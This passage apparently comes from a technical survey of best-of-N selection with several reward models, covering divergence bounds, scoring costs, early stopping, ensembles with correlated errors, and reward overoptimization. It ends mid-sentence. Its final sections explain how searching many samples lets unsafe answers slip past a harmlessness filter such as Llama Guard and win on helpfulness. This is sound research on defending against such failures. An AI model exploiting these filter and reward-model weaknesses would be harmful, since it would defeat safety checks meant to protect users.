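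Identifying hard prompts in advance also takes many samples. Rho and Lee generate 150 answers to each prompt and call the prompt hard if at most one is acceptable, which lets them reject, at the 1% level, the hypothesis that more than 5% of the model's answers to it are acceptable. Screening 500 prompts this way took 75,000 answers, which was feasible because their language model had only 270 million parameters.

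### How far selection moves the answers

More samples also let the selected answers differ more from what the reference policy normally writes. If no two answers tie, an answer that outscores a fraction $u$ of the reference policy's answers becomes $Nu^{N-1}$ times as likely under best-of-N. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives the KL divergence from the reference policy:

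$$\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\log\big(Nu^{N-1}\big)\,du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

This comes to 1.84 for 16 samples, 3.6 for 97 and 7.0 for 2,900.

The formula is an upper bound on the divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, although many papers state it as an equality. If a language model can give just two answers, each half the time, the divergence never exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, while the formula grows without limit as the number of samples increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is so improbable that a batch rarely contains the same one twice, which is usual for long answers.

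The bound still holds when the operator combines several scores through a weighted sum with fixed weights, a product or a lexicographic rule, because each of these ranks all possible answers in one fixed order. Rules that depend on the batch, such as standardizing the scores or measuring a tolerance from the best candidate, have no fixed order. For these, an argument from *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) gives a slightly weaker limit. Any rule can return an answer only if it is among the $N$ draws, so no answer becomes more than $N$ times as likely, and the divergence is at most $\log N$, or 2.77 for 16 samples.

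The tighter bound also covers batch-dependent rules. With finitely many possible answers, the output distributions that selection rules can produce form a polytope. Each corner uniquely maximizes the average of some score, so it is the output distribution of best-of-N on that score. Every other rule therefore has the same output distribution as a random mixture of best-of-N rules with fixed rankings. Because KL divergence is convex, the mixture's divergence is at most the largest divergence among its parts, and each part satisfies the bound of Beirami and colleagues.

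The bound does not cover two common practices. The first is sending a standard refusal when no sample passes, since the refusal is not one of the $N$ samples. If the reference policy would write that exact text with probability $e^{-50}$, sending it 44% of the time gives a divergence above 20, although the refusal is harmless. The second is selecting block by block. The bound then applies to each block rather than to the whole answer, and the bounds for the blocks add up. With twenty blocks and 16 options each, the total divergence could be as much as 37.

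The limit on likelihood matters more in practice than the divergence. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* notes that whether best-of-N finds a rare answer that exploits an error in the score depends on how often the reference policy writes such answers and on the number of draws. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful but scores highly, best-of-16 returns such an answer at most 0.16% of the time. The limit rises to about 1% with 97 samples and 25% with 2,900. An operator who draws thousands of samples to make up for conflicting scores therefore also gives best-of-N far more chances to select an answer that exploits a rare scoring error.

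### What an extra scorer costs to run

With $K$ reward models, the operator generates $N$ answers and computes $NK$ scores. If the language model and the reward models are all the same size, scoring an answer takes about as much arithmetic as generating it, but less time, because a reward model processes all the tokens at once. Counting the arithmetic to generate one answer as 1 unit, each candidate takes about 2 units with one reward model and 3 with two.

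That is 50% more per candidate, but the extra samples add much more. Best-of-16 with one reward model takes 32 units. Getting the same gain on each of two independent scores takes 97 samples at 3 units each, or 291 units, which is about nine times as much. If the two scores have a correlation of −0.5, it takes about 270 times as much as with one reward model.

*Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* reports an increase roughly in line with the 50%, although the methods it tests guide single tokens. On one A100 graphics processor, guiding the language model with a single reward model that covers both objectives took 14.3 seconds per prompt. Using a separate reward model for each objective took 22.3 seconds, or 56% more. The paper's own method took 67.0 seconds, so it spent about two thirds of its time on the game between the objectives.

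Swiss-Knife, the system by Karmakar and colleagues, is slower still relative to its base model:

| System | Tokens per second | Time for 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language model | 24.5 | 12 seconds |
| Swiss-Knife with one scorer | 4.83 | 62 seconds |
| Swiss-Knife with three scorers | 2.13 | 141 seconds |

The two additional scorers add 262 milliseconds to every token. If each scorer takes the same time, that is 131 milliseconds apiece, and everything else takes 76 milliseconds. Scoring takes most of the time partly because the scorers are built on a 7-billion-parameter model, while the model that writes the continuations has only 3 billion parameters. Swapping one scorer for another takes only 0.05 milliseconds.

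Running the model in parallel and reusing earlier computation can recover much of the time. *MATO* (2026), another method that adjusts each token for several objectives, runs the language model once per objective. Its time per token rose from 0.16 to 0.56 seconds as the number of objectives grew, but stayed between 0.12 and 0.15 seconds when the runs were parallel. Parallel runs still require the same amount of arithmetic. *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025) reduces the arithmetic by storing the model's internal state for the text so far, so the model doesn't reprocess that text at each step. With five candidates per step, this made generation more than four times as fast on 50 mathematics problems.

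### Scoring fewer answers

With a pass mark, the operator can also save work by running the harmlessness model on all $N$ candidates and then scoring only the passing ones for helpfulness. The choice stays the same, but at a pass rate of 0.4, 16 candidates need 22.4 scorings on average instead of 32.

Alternatively, the operator can score every candidate for helpfulness and then test them for harmlessness from the most helpful down, stopping at the first one that passes. That candidate wins, so the rest need no harmlessness score. For the six answers about household cleaners and a mark of 6, the operator tests A, B and C for harmlessness and then stops. If the scores are independent, this takes about $1/q$ harmlessness scorings, which makes a total of 18.5 scorings by both models at a pass rate of 0.4. When few answers pass, testing harmlessness first takes fewer scorings. At a pass rate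 of 0.05, it takes 16.8 on average, compared with 27.2 for testing helpfulness first. If one reward model is much smaller than the other, it should usually score the full batch even if that order takes more scorings, because each of its scorings takes less compute.

A weighted sum lets the operator skip fewer harmlessness scores, because a high score on one quality can make up for a low score on the other. Suppose the weights are equal, scores are capped at 10, and the operator has scored A, B, C and D on both qualities. D leads with a total of 13. E has a helpfulness score of 2, so its total can't exceed 12 and it needs no harmlessness score. F has a helpfulness score of 4 and could still reach 14, so the harmlessness model has to score it. Bradley–Terry scores have no upper limit, so with them the operator can't skip any answers this way.

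These methods reduce only the amount of scoring, and the language model still writes every answer in full. Speculative Rejection, a method from 2024, scores unfinished answers and stops generating those with low scores. It works only if early scores predict final ones, but an answer about cleaning products may not become dangerous until its last paragraph.

### Stopping early

An operator can also draw fewer answers when the first ones are already good. When Rho and Lee lowered the threshold for skipping their second batch of 16 answers to zero, the average time was 6.16 seconds, 23% less than the 7.98 seconds for always drawing 32.

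How much another batch is worth depends on the best answer so far. If that answer outscores a fraction $u$ of the reference policy's answers, then $N$ more samples raise the fraction on average by

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - u + \frac{u^{N+1}}{N+1}.$$

After 16 samples, the best answer typically outscores 94% of the reference policy's answers, and 16 more samples would add only about 2 percentage points. If the best of the first 16 outscores only 80%, 16 more would add 14 points.

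*AdaBoN* (2025) uses the first batch to divide a fixed total of samples among a group of prompts, giving more to those likely to benefit. This suits a large job that can run overnight. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* points out that a single user gains nothing from it, because with only one prompt, the method always generates the full number of samples and takes two rounds to do so.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* assigns a penalty to each answer and to each second of waiting. It uses the time the first batch took to predict how long a second will take, and draws the second only if the expected improvement exceeds the predicted penalty. A slow first batch suggests that the server is busy, so the method accepts a lower score.

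The paper tests the method by simulation with four language models, three reward models and two sets of prompts, using recorded rewards and randomly generated waiting times. The table shows how much of the combined cost the method saved while reaching the same average quantile as best-of-40. "Fixed" means the rule ignores how long the first batch took.

| How waiting time depends on batch size | One second costs as much as 10 answers: fixed, latency-aware | One second costs as much as 100 answers: fixed, latency-aware |
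|---|---|---|
| Not at all | −0.3%, 0.5% | 0.0%, 0.0% |
| Half of it grows with the batch | −0.5%, 2.6% | −0.1%, 2.6% |
| In full proportion | 10.3%, 14.0% | 9.9%, 28.2% |

The savings are large only if a bigger batch takes proportionally longer, as on a full server that writes the answers one after another. When the server can write all the answers at once, drawing 40 together is nearly the best plan. The simulations also suited the latency-aware rule, because the first batch's time predicted the second's perfectly and waiting times varied widely.

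If waiting time doesn't matter, the method saves 10.1% of the answers. It would save 25.0% if it had each answer's exact rank among all the reference policy's answers. Drawing one answer at a time and stopping at a well-chosen threshold would save almost half, but the user would have to wait for about 20 answers in a row.

All these experiments used a single reward. The same stopping rules work with several scores if the operator combines them by a fixed formula. But if the operator standardizes scores within the batch, a second batch changes the total of every answer already scored. If there is a pass mark, the operator should count a batch with no passing answer as the worst possible result, so that the hard prompts get the extra samples.

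## What does disagreement between reward models show?

An operator who scores each candidate with several reward models will often see the models disagree. If two models measure the same quality, their disagreement means at least one is wrong, but models that measure different qualities can disagree and both be right, because a helpful answer can also be harmful.

Suppose one answer gets scores of 9 and 3, and another gets 6 and 6. If each pair of scores comes from two harmlessness models with independent errors of similar size, the average is a sensible estimate, and the answers look equally harmless. If the first score is for helpfulness and the second is for harmlessness, the averages are still equal even though the first answer is much more harmful.

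Suppose copy $j$ of the reward model for quality $k$ gives an answer the score $r_{kj} = q_k + e_{kj}$, where $q_k$ is the true quality and $e_{kj}$ is the error. Scores from two copies for the same quality differ by $e_{k1}-e_{k2}$. Scores from a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model differ by the difference in their errors plus $q_{\text{help}}-q_{\text{harm}}$, where $q_{\text{harm}}$ is true harmlessness. Averaging more copies shrinks independent errors but doesn't change the difference in true qualities. The operator should therefore average copies within each quality and use the selection rule to make the trade-off between qualities.

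### Telling an error from a conflict

A first test of whether a disagreement comes from chance differences in training is to retrain each reward model with several random seeds. If five copies of the helpfulness model score answer A near 9 and five copies of the harmlessness model score it near 2, chance can't explain the gap. If the harmlessness copies' scores range from 2 to 9, the apparent conflict may be noise.

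*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) examined ten identically trained reward models on chat, safety and reasoning data, and concluded that their disagreement reflects real differences in learned preferences. The compact version of this ensemble has ten scoring layers, each with about 2,000 trained parameters, on top of one shared language model. Any mistake from the shared model affects all ten scores, so their disagreement understates the possible error.

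Retraining can't expose a mistake that every copy makes. To find one, the operator needs people to judge a sample of answers for each quality separately. If they also find A helpful and harmful, the conflict is real, but if they find it harmless, the harmlessness copies share an error. Human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different answers on about half of the BeaverTails pairs, so real conflict is common on safety-related questions.

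Agreement between copies also doesn't mean that people agree. If annotators split evenly over which of two answers is more harmful, every well-fitted Bradley–Terry copy gives the two answers nearly the same score.

### Three rules for combining copies

With $k$ copies scoring an answer $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the usual rules are the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

$$\bar r = \frac1k\sum_j r_j, \qquad \min_j r_j, \qquad \bar r - \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_j (r_j-\bar r)^2.$$

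The table applies them to two answers, with $\lambda = 0.5$:

| Answer | Scores from three copies | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 4, 4 | 6.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Q | 6, 5, 5 | 5.3 | 5 | 5.2 |

The mean selects P because of a single high score, and the two cautious rules select Q. Q is the better choice if the 10 is a mistake. But the cautious rules would also select Q over an answer with scores of 10, 10 and 4, where the low score is more likely to be the mistake.

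When applied across different qualities, the variance penalty can even select an answer that is worse than another on one quality and better on none. An answer scoring 5 for both helpfulness and harmlessness keeps its total of 5, while one scoring 10 for helpfulness and 5 for harmlessness gets 4.4, because the penalty treats the extra helpfulness as a sign of error.

The minimum and the variance also depend on the offsets of the scores, which Bradley–Terry training leaves free to vary between prompts. The mean needs no correction for this, because an offset shifts its value equally for every answer to a prompt. But if one copy scores every answer to a prompt 20 points higher than the others do, that copy has no effect on the minimum. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, fix this by adding $\eta\,(r(x,y_w)+r(x,y_l))^2$ to the training loss, with a small $\eta$,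 which pulls the midpoint of each training pair's scores towards zero.

### Two experiments from 2023

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested the three rules in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. They trained the five smaller reward models on the same data, changing only the random seed. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the training labels to simulate disagreement among annotators. They ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 candidates per prompt.

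With correct labels, the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty each improved the final score by up to about 30% over the average for a single reward model. With flipped labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but using the mean led to overoptimization, while using the minimum or the variance penalty did not. Four or five copies of the reward model gave most of the benefit.

Randomly flipped labels are an easy case for an ensemble because they contain no pattern for the copies to learn. Real annotators can share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, and every copy can learn it.

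Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons to look for such shared errors. They pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point or less on most tasks. Yet when choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue.

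Ensembles selected better answers than single reward models did. On summaries, a larger reward model scored the answer chosen by an average single model higher than the policy's answer without selection 85.3% of the time. Averaging the scores of five models from the same pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five from different runs raised it to 90%. The rule for combining scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. This differs from what Coste and colleagues found with noisy labels, perhaps because Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 candidates, and the mean's weakness may appear only in much larger searches.

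Reinforcement learning with the ensembles exposed the errors their members shared, because it moves a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-N does. The share of helpful-dialogue answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%, and summaries doubled in length. The ensembles didn't prevent either change, because their members agreed in rewarding both.

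### Errors that every model shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Split each model's error into a part $c$ that all $J$ models share and an individual part $u_j$, all independent of one another. If disagreement means the variance of the models' scores for one answer, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u).$$

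The shared error appears only in the first formula. If five models have no shared error and individual errors of variance 1, their expected disagreement is 0.8 and the error of their mean has variance 0.2. If they instead have a shared error of variance 1 and individual errors of variance 0.1, expected disagreement falls to 0.08, which looks reassuring, but the variance of the mean's error rises to 1.02.

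No method of combining the scores can separate an answer's true quality from an error that all the models share. If the answer's true quality were higher and every model's error lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. So when five models all favor lists, their scores are the same whether lists are better or all five models are biased, and only outside evidence can show which is true. A stronger language model is an imperfect source of that evidence because, as Afrin and Shihab prove, its own independent errors look exactly like an error shared by the whole ensemble.

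Shared errors also limit what extra models can add. If the errors have equal variance and an average correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ models reduce the variance of the mean's error only as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones would. This number never exceeds $1/\rho$, so at a correlation of 0.2 even a thousand models are worth fewer than five. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a matching ceiling on the accuracy of a combined evaluator.

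*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations among language models prompted to choose the better of two answers. The table gives its results on 300 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. A tied vote counts as wrong.

| Judges | Number | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
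| Open-weight | 10 | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66.3% |
| Gemini | 3 | 65% | 0.32 | 1.82 | 65.3% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| All six frontier judges | 6 | 68% | 0.41 | 1.96 | 67.3% |
| Six frontier and five open-weight | 11 | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71.3% |

The strongest judges, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, shared the most errors, even though they come from three different companies. Their majority vote was slightly less accurate than their individual average. Adding weaker open-weight judges to the frontier judges raised the effective number of judges, but the vote of all eleven was only about as accurate as a typical judge among the top three.

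*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. On RewardBench, however, Hossain and colleagues found nearly the same correlation between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between the three Gemini models (0.40). Using judges from several providers therefore does not guarantee independent errors.

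Some of the measured correlation may come from the reference labels. On RewardBench, the GPT, Claude and Grok judges were 92% accurate with an error correlation of 0.56. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge independently made real mistakes on another 4% of pairs, the judges would appear 92% accurate with a correlation of about 0.48. On the safety data, some "errors" may be disagreements between the judges and the annotators about what counts as safe.

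For a harmlessness filter, the correlation between the models' errors matters more than the number of models. Suppose each of five models passes a given kind of harmful answer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five pass such an answer once in 100,000 cases. If they always make the same errors, requiring all five to pass an answer is no safer than using one model.

### Weighting and counting many evaluators

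Experiments with large, mixed groups of evaluators mostly use tasks with a correct answer, which lets researchers measure each evaluator's reliability. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) combined 33 evaluators, consisting of reward models and prompted judges, to choose among answers from Llama 3.3 70B. Used alone, the evaluators' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points. A plain average gives the worst evaluator as much influence as the best. Weights learned from full answer labels beat the plain average by a mean of 7.8 points and by as much as 11.2.

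Those weights required far more labels than an operator would normally have. With labels for only 1% of the data, the accuracy of the learned weights dropped by 20.1% on average. The researchers' system, Weaver, therefore uses the labelled 1% mainly to estimate $p$, the share of answers that are correct, and infers each evaluator's reliability from how often it agrees with the others. It converts the scores to yes-or-no votes and drops the least useful evaluators. If evaluator $i$ approves correct answers with probability $a_i$ and wrong ones with probability $b_i$, then

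$$P(i \text{ and } j \text{ both approve}) = p\,a_i a_j + (1-p)\,b_i b_j.$$

Computing the left side requires no labels. Weaver writes this equation for every pair of evaluators, along with similar equations for their other votes, and uses them to estimate the unknown probabilities. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute how likely each answer is to be correct. Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, about the level of OpenAI's o3-mini, although the model writing the answers was not a reasoning model.

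The equation assumes that the evaluators' votes are independent of one another, given whether the answer is correct. Evaluators with a shared bias violate this assumption and can look reliable because they agree with one another. The method also assumes that all the votes concern the same underlying fact. If an operator gave it eight helpfulness models and one harmlessness model, the harmlessness model would often be outvoted and could look inaccurate, so Weaver might give it little weight or drop it. An operator should therefore apply this weighting separately to the evaluators of each quality.

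In *Multi-Agent Verification*, Lifshitz, McIlraith and Du (2025) choose the answer that gets the most approvals from a set of verifiers. They create 20 verifiers by prompting two inexpensive language models in different ways. Each verifier approves or rejects an answer on one aspect, such as mathematical correctness or logical soundness. For each subject, they use only the verifiers that worked best on a validation set.

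Counting verifiers' approvals did better than best-of-16 with one reward model in 21 of 32 comparisons, worse in 6 and equally well in 5. The comparisons covered eight language models on four benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge, science and coding. With 256 candidates from Gemini 1.5 Flash, counting approvals reached 69% accuracy on mathematics, while the single reward model levelled off at around 61%. A varied set of verifiers also beat repeated queries to the single best verifier in seven of eight comparisons. Repeating the query removes that verifier's random variation, but the verifier still misses the same kinds of error.

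Counting approvals suits these tasks because every aspect is evidence of whether the answer is right. Adding a harm check as one more vote would be dangerous. An answer that failed the check but had nine approvals for quality would beat one that passed it and had seven, by nine votes to eight.

Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, keep requirements out of the sum. Candidates first have to pass basic checks, such as whether a program runs. A weighted sum of the logarithms of softer scores then ranks the rest, with weights that a language model picks for each task before seeing any candidates. On 150 competitive-programming problems with eight candidates each, the average share of hidden tests that the chosen program passed was:

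| Selection method | Qwen2.5-Coder | Codestral |
|---|---|---|
| First sample | 0.481 | 0.380 |
| All soft scores, equal weights | 0.643 | 0.568 |
| All soft scores, weights picked per problem | 0.656 | 0.587 |
| Share of available tests passed, alone | 0.676 | 0.601 |

One criterion did better alone than when combined with scores for code structure and quality, which only diluted its influence. Across the paper's other benchmarks, picking weights for each task was no better overall than using equal weights. Candidates that passed the basic checks had such similar soft scores that changing the weights rarely affected which one was chosen.

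On a benchmark that tests code for both correctness and security, the combined score beat each criterion used alone, because both properties counted towards the result. Dilution is therefore a reason to leave out weak measures of a quality, but not to leave out a quality that matters.

The security tests are the closest these experiments come to measuring harm objectively. For most answers to people's questions, no program can check for harm, so an operator has to rely on human labels instead of a test pass rate, and annotators often disagree about what is harmful.

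### Penalizing uncertain scores

Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty helps only if the uncertain scores are the wrong ones. Karmakar and colleagues tested this on 125 harmlessness prompts with Swiss-Knife, a system that discounts one continuation's lead over another when the two are uncertain. It estimates the uncertainty from how confidently its scorers predict each token. The researchers compared the real estimates with estimates shuffled among the continuations at every step, and with estimates all set to zero.

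On a combined measure of quality and safety, the shuffled uncertainty estimates scored 0.009 higher than the real ones, which is well within the noise. They scored 0.025 higher than setting uncertainty to zero (95% interval 0.004 to 0.049). The benefit seems to come from making all comparisons less decisive rather than from identifying which scores are unreliable.

Karmakar and colleagues had predicted this because their stability bound stays the same when the estimates are shuffled. But performance can change even if the bound doesn't. Their better explanation is that confidence about the next word is largely unrelated to errors in the reward. An answer can be fluent and predictable while the harmlessness model's score for it is badly wrong.

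The result suggests an easy test for uncertainty penalties, though it doesn't show that they all fail and isn't direct evidence about disagreement between retrained copies. An operator who subtracts a multiple of the variance from each candidate's score can shuffle the variances among the candidates and rerun the selection on labelled prompts. If the real variances do no better than the shuffled ones, the penalty isn't finding errors.

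Yu, Wu and Block (2026) show in *From Curiosity to Caution* that a more informative penalty can work. They train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers from the language model. They then subtract a multiple of the network's squared error from the reward, which penalizes unusual answers because the network predicts their features poorly. With 512 candidates on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 71.5% to 81.1%. When the network instead learned to predict the features of a random network, accuracy reached at most 74.9%. So the penalty works much better when it is based on the reward model's features.

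On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, using the reward model alone to choose answers gave a correct one only 1.7% of the time. Adding the penalty raised this to 11.0%, but ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer raised it to 22.1%.

Familiarity is a useful guide when the language model usually solves the problem in a standard format, but it is a weaker guide to harm. A kind of harmful answer that the reference policy often writes will look familiar and receive little penalty, while an unusually careful warning may receive a large one.

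## Does searching harder weaken a harmlessness filter?

Suppose a harmlessness filter wrongly passes one answer in a thousand. This rarely matters if the operator draws a single answer. But if the operator draws thousands and sends the most helpful one that passes, the filter will probably let through at least one harmful answer, and the user will receive it if it scores highest on helpfulness.

### Overoptimization with one reward model

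In 2022, Gao and colleagues showed that true quality first rises and then falls as best-of-N searches harder. They wrote $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy and found that the gain in true quality follows

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that value. Because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of $N$, quality declines slowly as $N$ increases. If quality peaked at 16 samples, it would return to its starting level at about 4,200. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons reduced the loss of quality.

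Huang and colleagues explain why more samples can hurt. Let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's root-mean-square error on random answers from the reference policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is large if the reference policy seldom writes the answers that the comparison policy prefers. The first term is the risk that the batch contains no good answer, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The second comes from errors in the scores. Best-of-N can make an answer up to $N$ times as likely, so a rare answer with a large error can come to matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues also construct cases where the loss really does grow with $\sqrt{N}$.

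The damage in practice depends on the reward model. Huang and colleagues used four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers to school mathematics problems from Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model. Compared with no selection, the smallest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the largest raised it by 13.1%. On the same kind of problem, Yu and colleagues measured 71.5% accuracy with 512 samples, down from a peak of 79.3%.

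### How a filter's mistakes reach the user

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* extends the analysis to a method that keeps only answers above a harmlessness threshold, then picks the one with the highest helpfulness score. The paper divides the failure into two stages. In contamination, unsafe answers pass the threshold. In amplification, picking the highest helpfulness score further increases the share of unsafe answers.

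The household-cleaner answers show both. With a pass mark of 6, the rule returns C. If the harmlessness model mistakenly gives A a 6 instead of a 2, A passes and wins, because its helpfulness score of 9 is the highest. This can happen even when the helpfulness scores are accurate, since an answer that complies with a harmful request may be more helpful to the person asking.

To see when amplification occurs, take one random answer from the reference policy. Let $S(t)$ be the probability that it is safe, passes the filter and scores above $t$ for helpfulness, and let $U(t)$ be the same probability for an unsafe answer. An unsafe answer is certain to win if at least one of the $N$ candidates is unsafe, passes and scores above $t$, while no safe passing candidate does. The probability of an unsafe selection is therefore at least

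$$\big(1-S(t)\big)^N - \big(1-S(t)-U(t)\big)^N$$

for every $t$. Suppose no safe answer ever scores above some level, but 1% of all answers are unsafe, pass and score above it. Then the rule returns an unsafe answer at least 63% of the time with 100 samples and 99% with 500.

The general condition concerns the upper tails, meaning how often very high scores occur in each group. The probability of an unsafe selection approaches 1 if there are levels $t_N$ for which

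$$N\,S(t_N) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad N\,U(t_N) \to \infty.$$

A large enough batch will almost surely contain an unsafe answer that passes the filter and scores above the level, but no safe answer that does both. This condition doesn't depend on the filter's average accuracy, since even a tiny group of unsafe answers can have the heavier tail.

The paper's simplest example has only two possible answers. The reference policy writes a safe one with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and an unsafe one with probability $\varepsilon$. Both pass, and the unsafe one has the higher helpfulness score, so it wins whenever it appears in the batch:

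$$P(\text{unsafe}) = 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N.$$

This becomes likely after about $1/\varepsilon$ samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the probability is 1.6% for 16 samples, 63% for 1,000 and 95% for 3,000. Yet the filter looks excellent by the usual measure, with a root-mean-square error of only 0.03 when the pass mark is 0.95. The helpfulness model's error can be arbitrarily small.

A rule can return only answers in the batch, so this is also the worst case for any helpfulness model when a share $\varepsilon$ of all answers are unsafe and pass the filter.

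### A simulation with a rare unsafe group

The paper simulates a less extreme case in which 39% of answers are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe passing answers have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, so an accurate reward model would favor the safe ones. But the learned scores have random errors, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

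With one candidate, 2.3% of the returned answers were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true reward had fallen from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing at random among the answers that passed the filter kept the unsafe share near its starting level, so the filter's mistakes alone don't explain the rise.

The danger would be hard to notice in a small test. Under the same distributions, about 3% of selected answers would be unsafe with 16 candidates, but 29% would be unsafe with 256 and about half with 600. When the paper gave both groups the same error spread, unsafe selections fell to zero by 32 candidates. Whether more search makes selection safer or more dangerous therefore depends on the tails of the distributions.

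Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, reach the same condition for right and wrong answers to problems with checkable solutions. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions, the group with the larger standard deviation wins in the end, even if its mean is lower. With means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c < \sigma_w$ for correct and wrong answers, they estimate that the wrong answers catch up at a sample size $N^*$ given by

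$$\ln N^* = \frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2.$$

The estimate doesn't account for how rare each group is. For the simulation above, it gives 1.3 samples, but unsafe answers don't win half the time until about 600 samples.

### A test with a language model

The main experiment in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* used 714 test prompts from three collections of harmful requests. The language model, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, generated 256 answers to each prompt. An answer passed the filter if Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, gave it at least a 95% probability of being safe. Beaver, the reward model released with Safe RLHF, scored helpfulness. A classifier made for the HarmBench safety benchmark determined which of the selected answers were really unsafe.

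The share of returned answers that were unsafe rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. The researchers then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same answers, filter and safety labels. This time, the unsafe share fell to 6.8%.

An unsafe answer can win either because no safe answer passes the filter or because it outscores every safe answer that does. The table separates these cases and leaves out batches where nothing passed. Some totals differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

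| Why the unsafe answer won | One candidate | 256, ranked by Beaver | 256, ranked by Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe answer passed | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| It outscored the safe ones | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| Total | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

A larger batch almost always contains a safe answer, so failures caused by having no safe answer to choose become rare. But it also usually contains more unsafe answers, which makes it more likely that one of them scores high on helpfulness. The second effect was larger than the first with Beaver and smaller with Skywork.

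Because the two runs differ only in the ranking, the reversal means that an operator couldn't predict from Llama Guard's accuracy alone whether drawing more samples would make the system safer. In the paper's plots, unsafe answers had the heavier upper tail under Beaver, while safe answers did under Skywork. This is probably because Beaver learned from judgments of helpfulness alone, while Skywork learned from broader preferences, which can count harm against an answer. If so, separating helpfulness from harmlessness means that the helpfulness model no longer offers any protection when the filter fails.

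A second filter, Google's ShieldGemma, gave a similar but smaller rise with Beaver. The unsafe share of returned answers went from 12.1% with one candidate to 14.8% with 256, with standard errors of about 1.0 and 1.3 points. The change for users was larger, because the system returned nothing 14.2% of the time with one candidate and only 1.3% of the time with 256. If those cases count as safe, the share of all prompts that got an unsafe answer rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%. When both safe and unsafe answers passed the filter, an unsafe one had the highest score 35% of the time.

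The experiment has two limitations. First, it treated the HarmBench classifier's labels as correct, but that classifier also makes mistakes. Some of the answers counted as unsafe may only reflect a difference between its criteria and Llama Guard's. Second, all the prompts were adversarial. If 1% of an assistant's prompts were like these, the rise with Beaver would add about one unsafe answer per 2,300 prompts.

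### Limiting the departure from the filtered answers

One remedy is to follow the helpfulness scores less closely, as Huang and colleagues proposed for a single reward model. Their method draws an answer at random, favoring higher-scoring answers, and penalizes distributions that put too much weight on a few answers. Their guarantee doesn't weaken as $N$ grows. On school mathematics, the method turned the 5.6% loss with the smallest reward model into a 0.9% gain, but it did no better than best-of-N with the two largest.

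*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* applies the idea to the answers that pass the filter. The program first limits the helpfulness scores to a fixed range, giving $\tilde r$. It then draws a passing answer with probability proportional to

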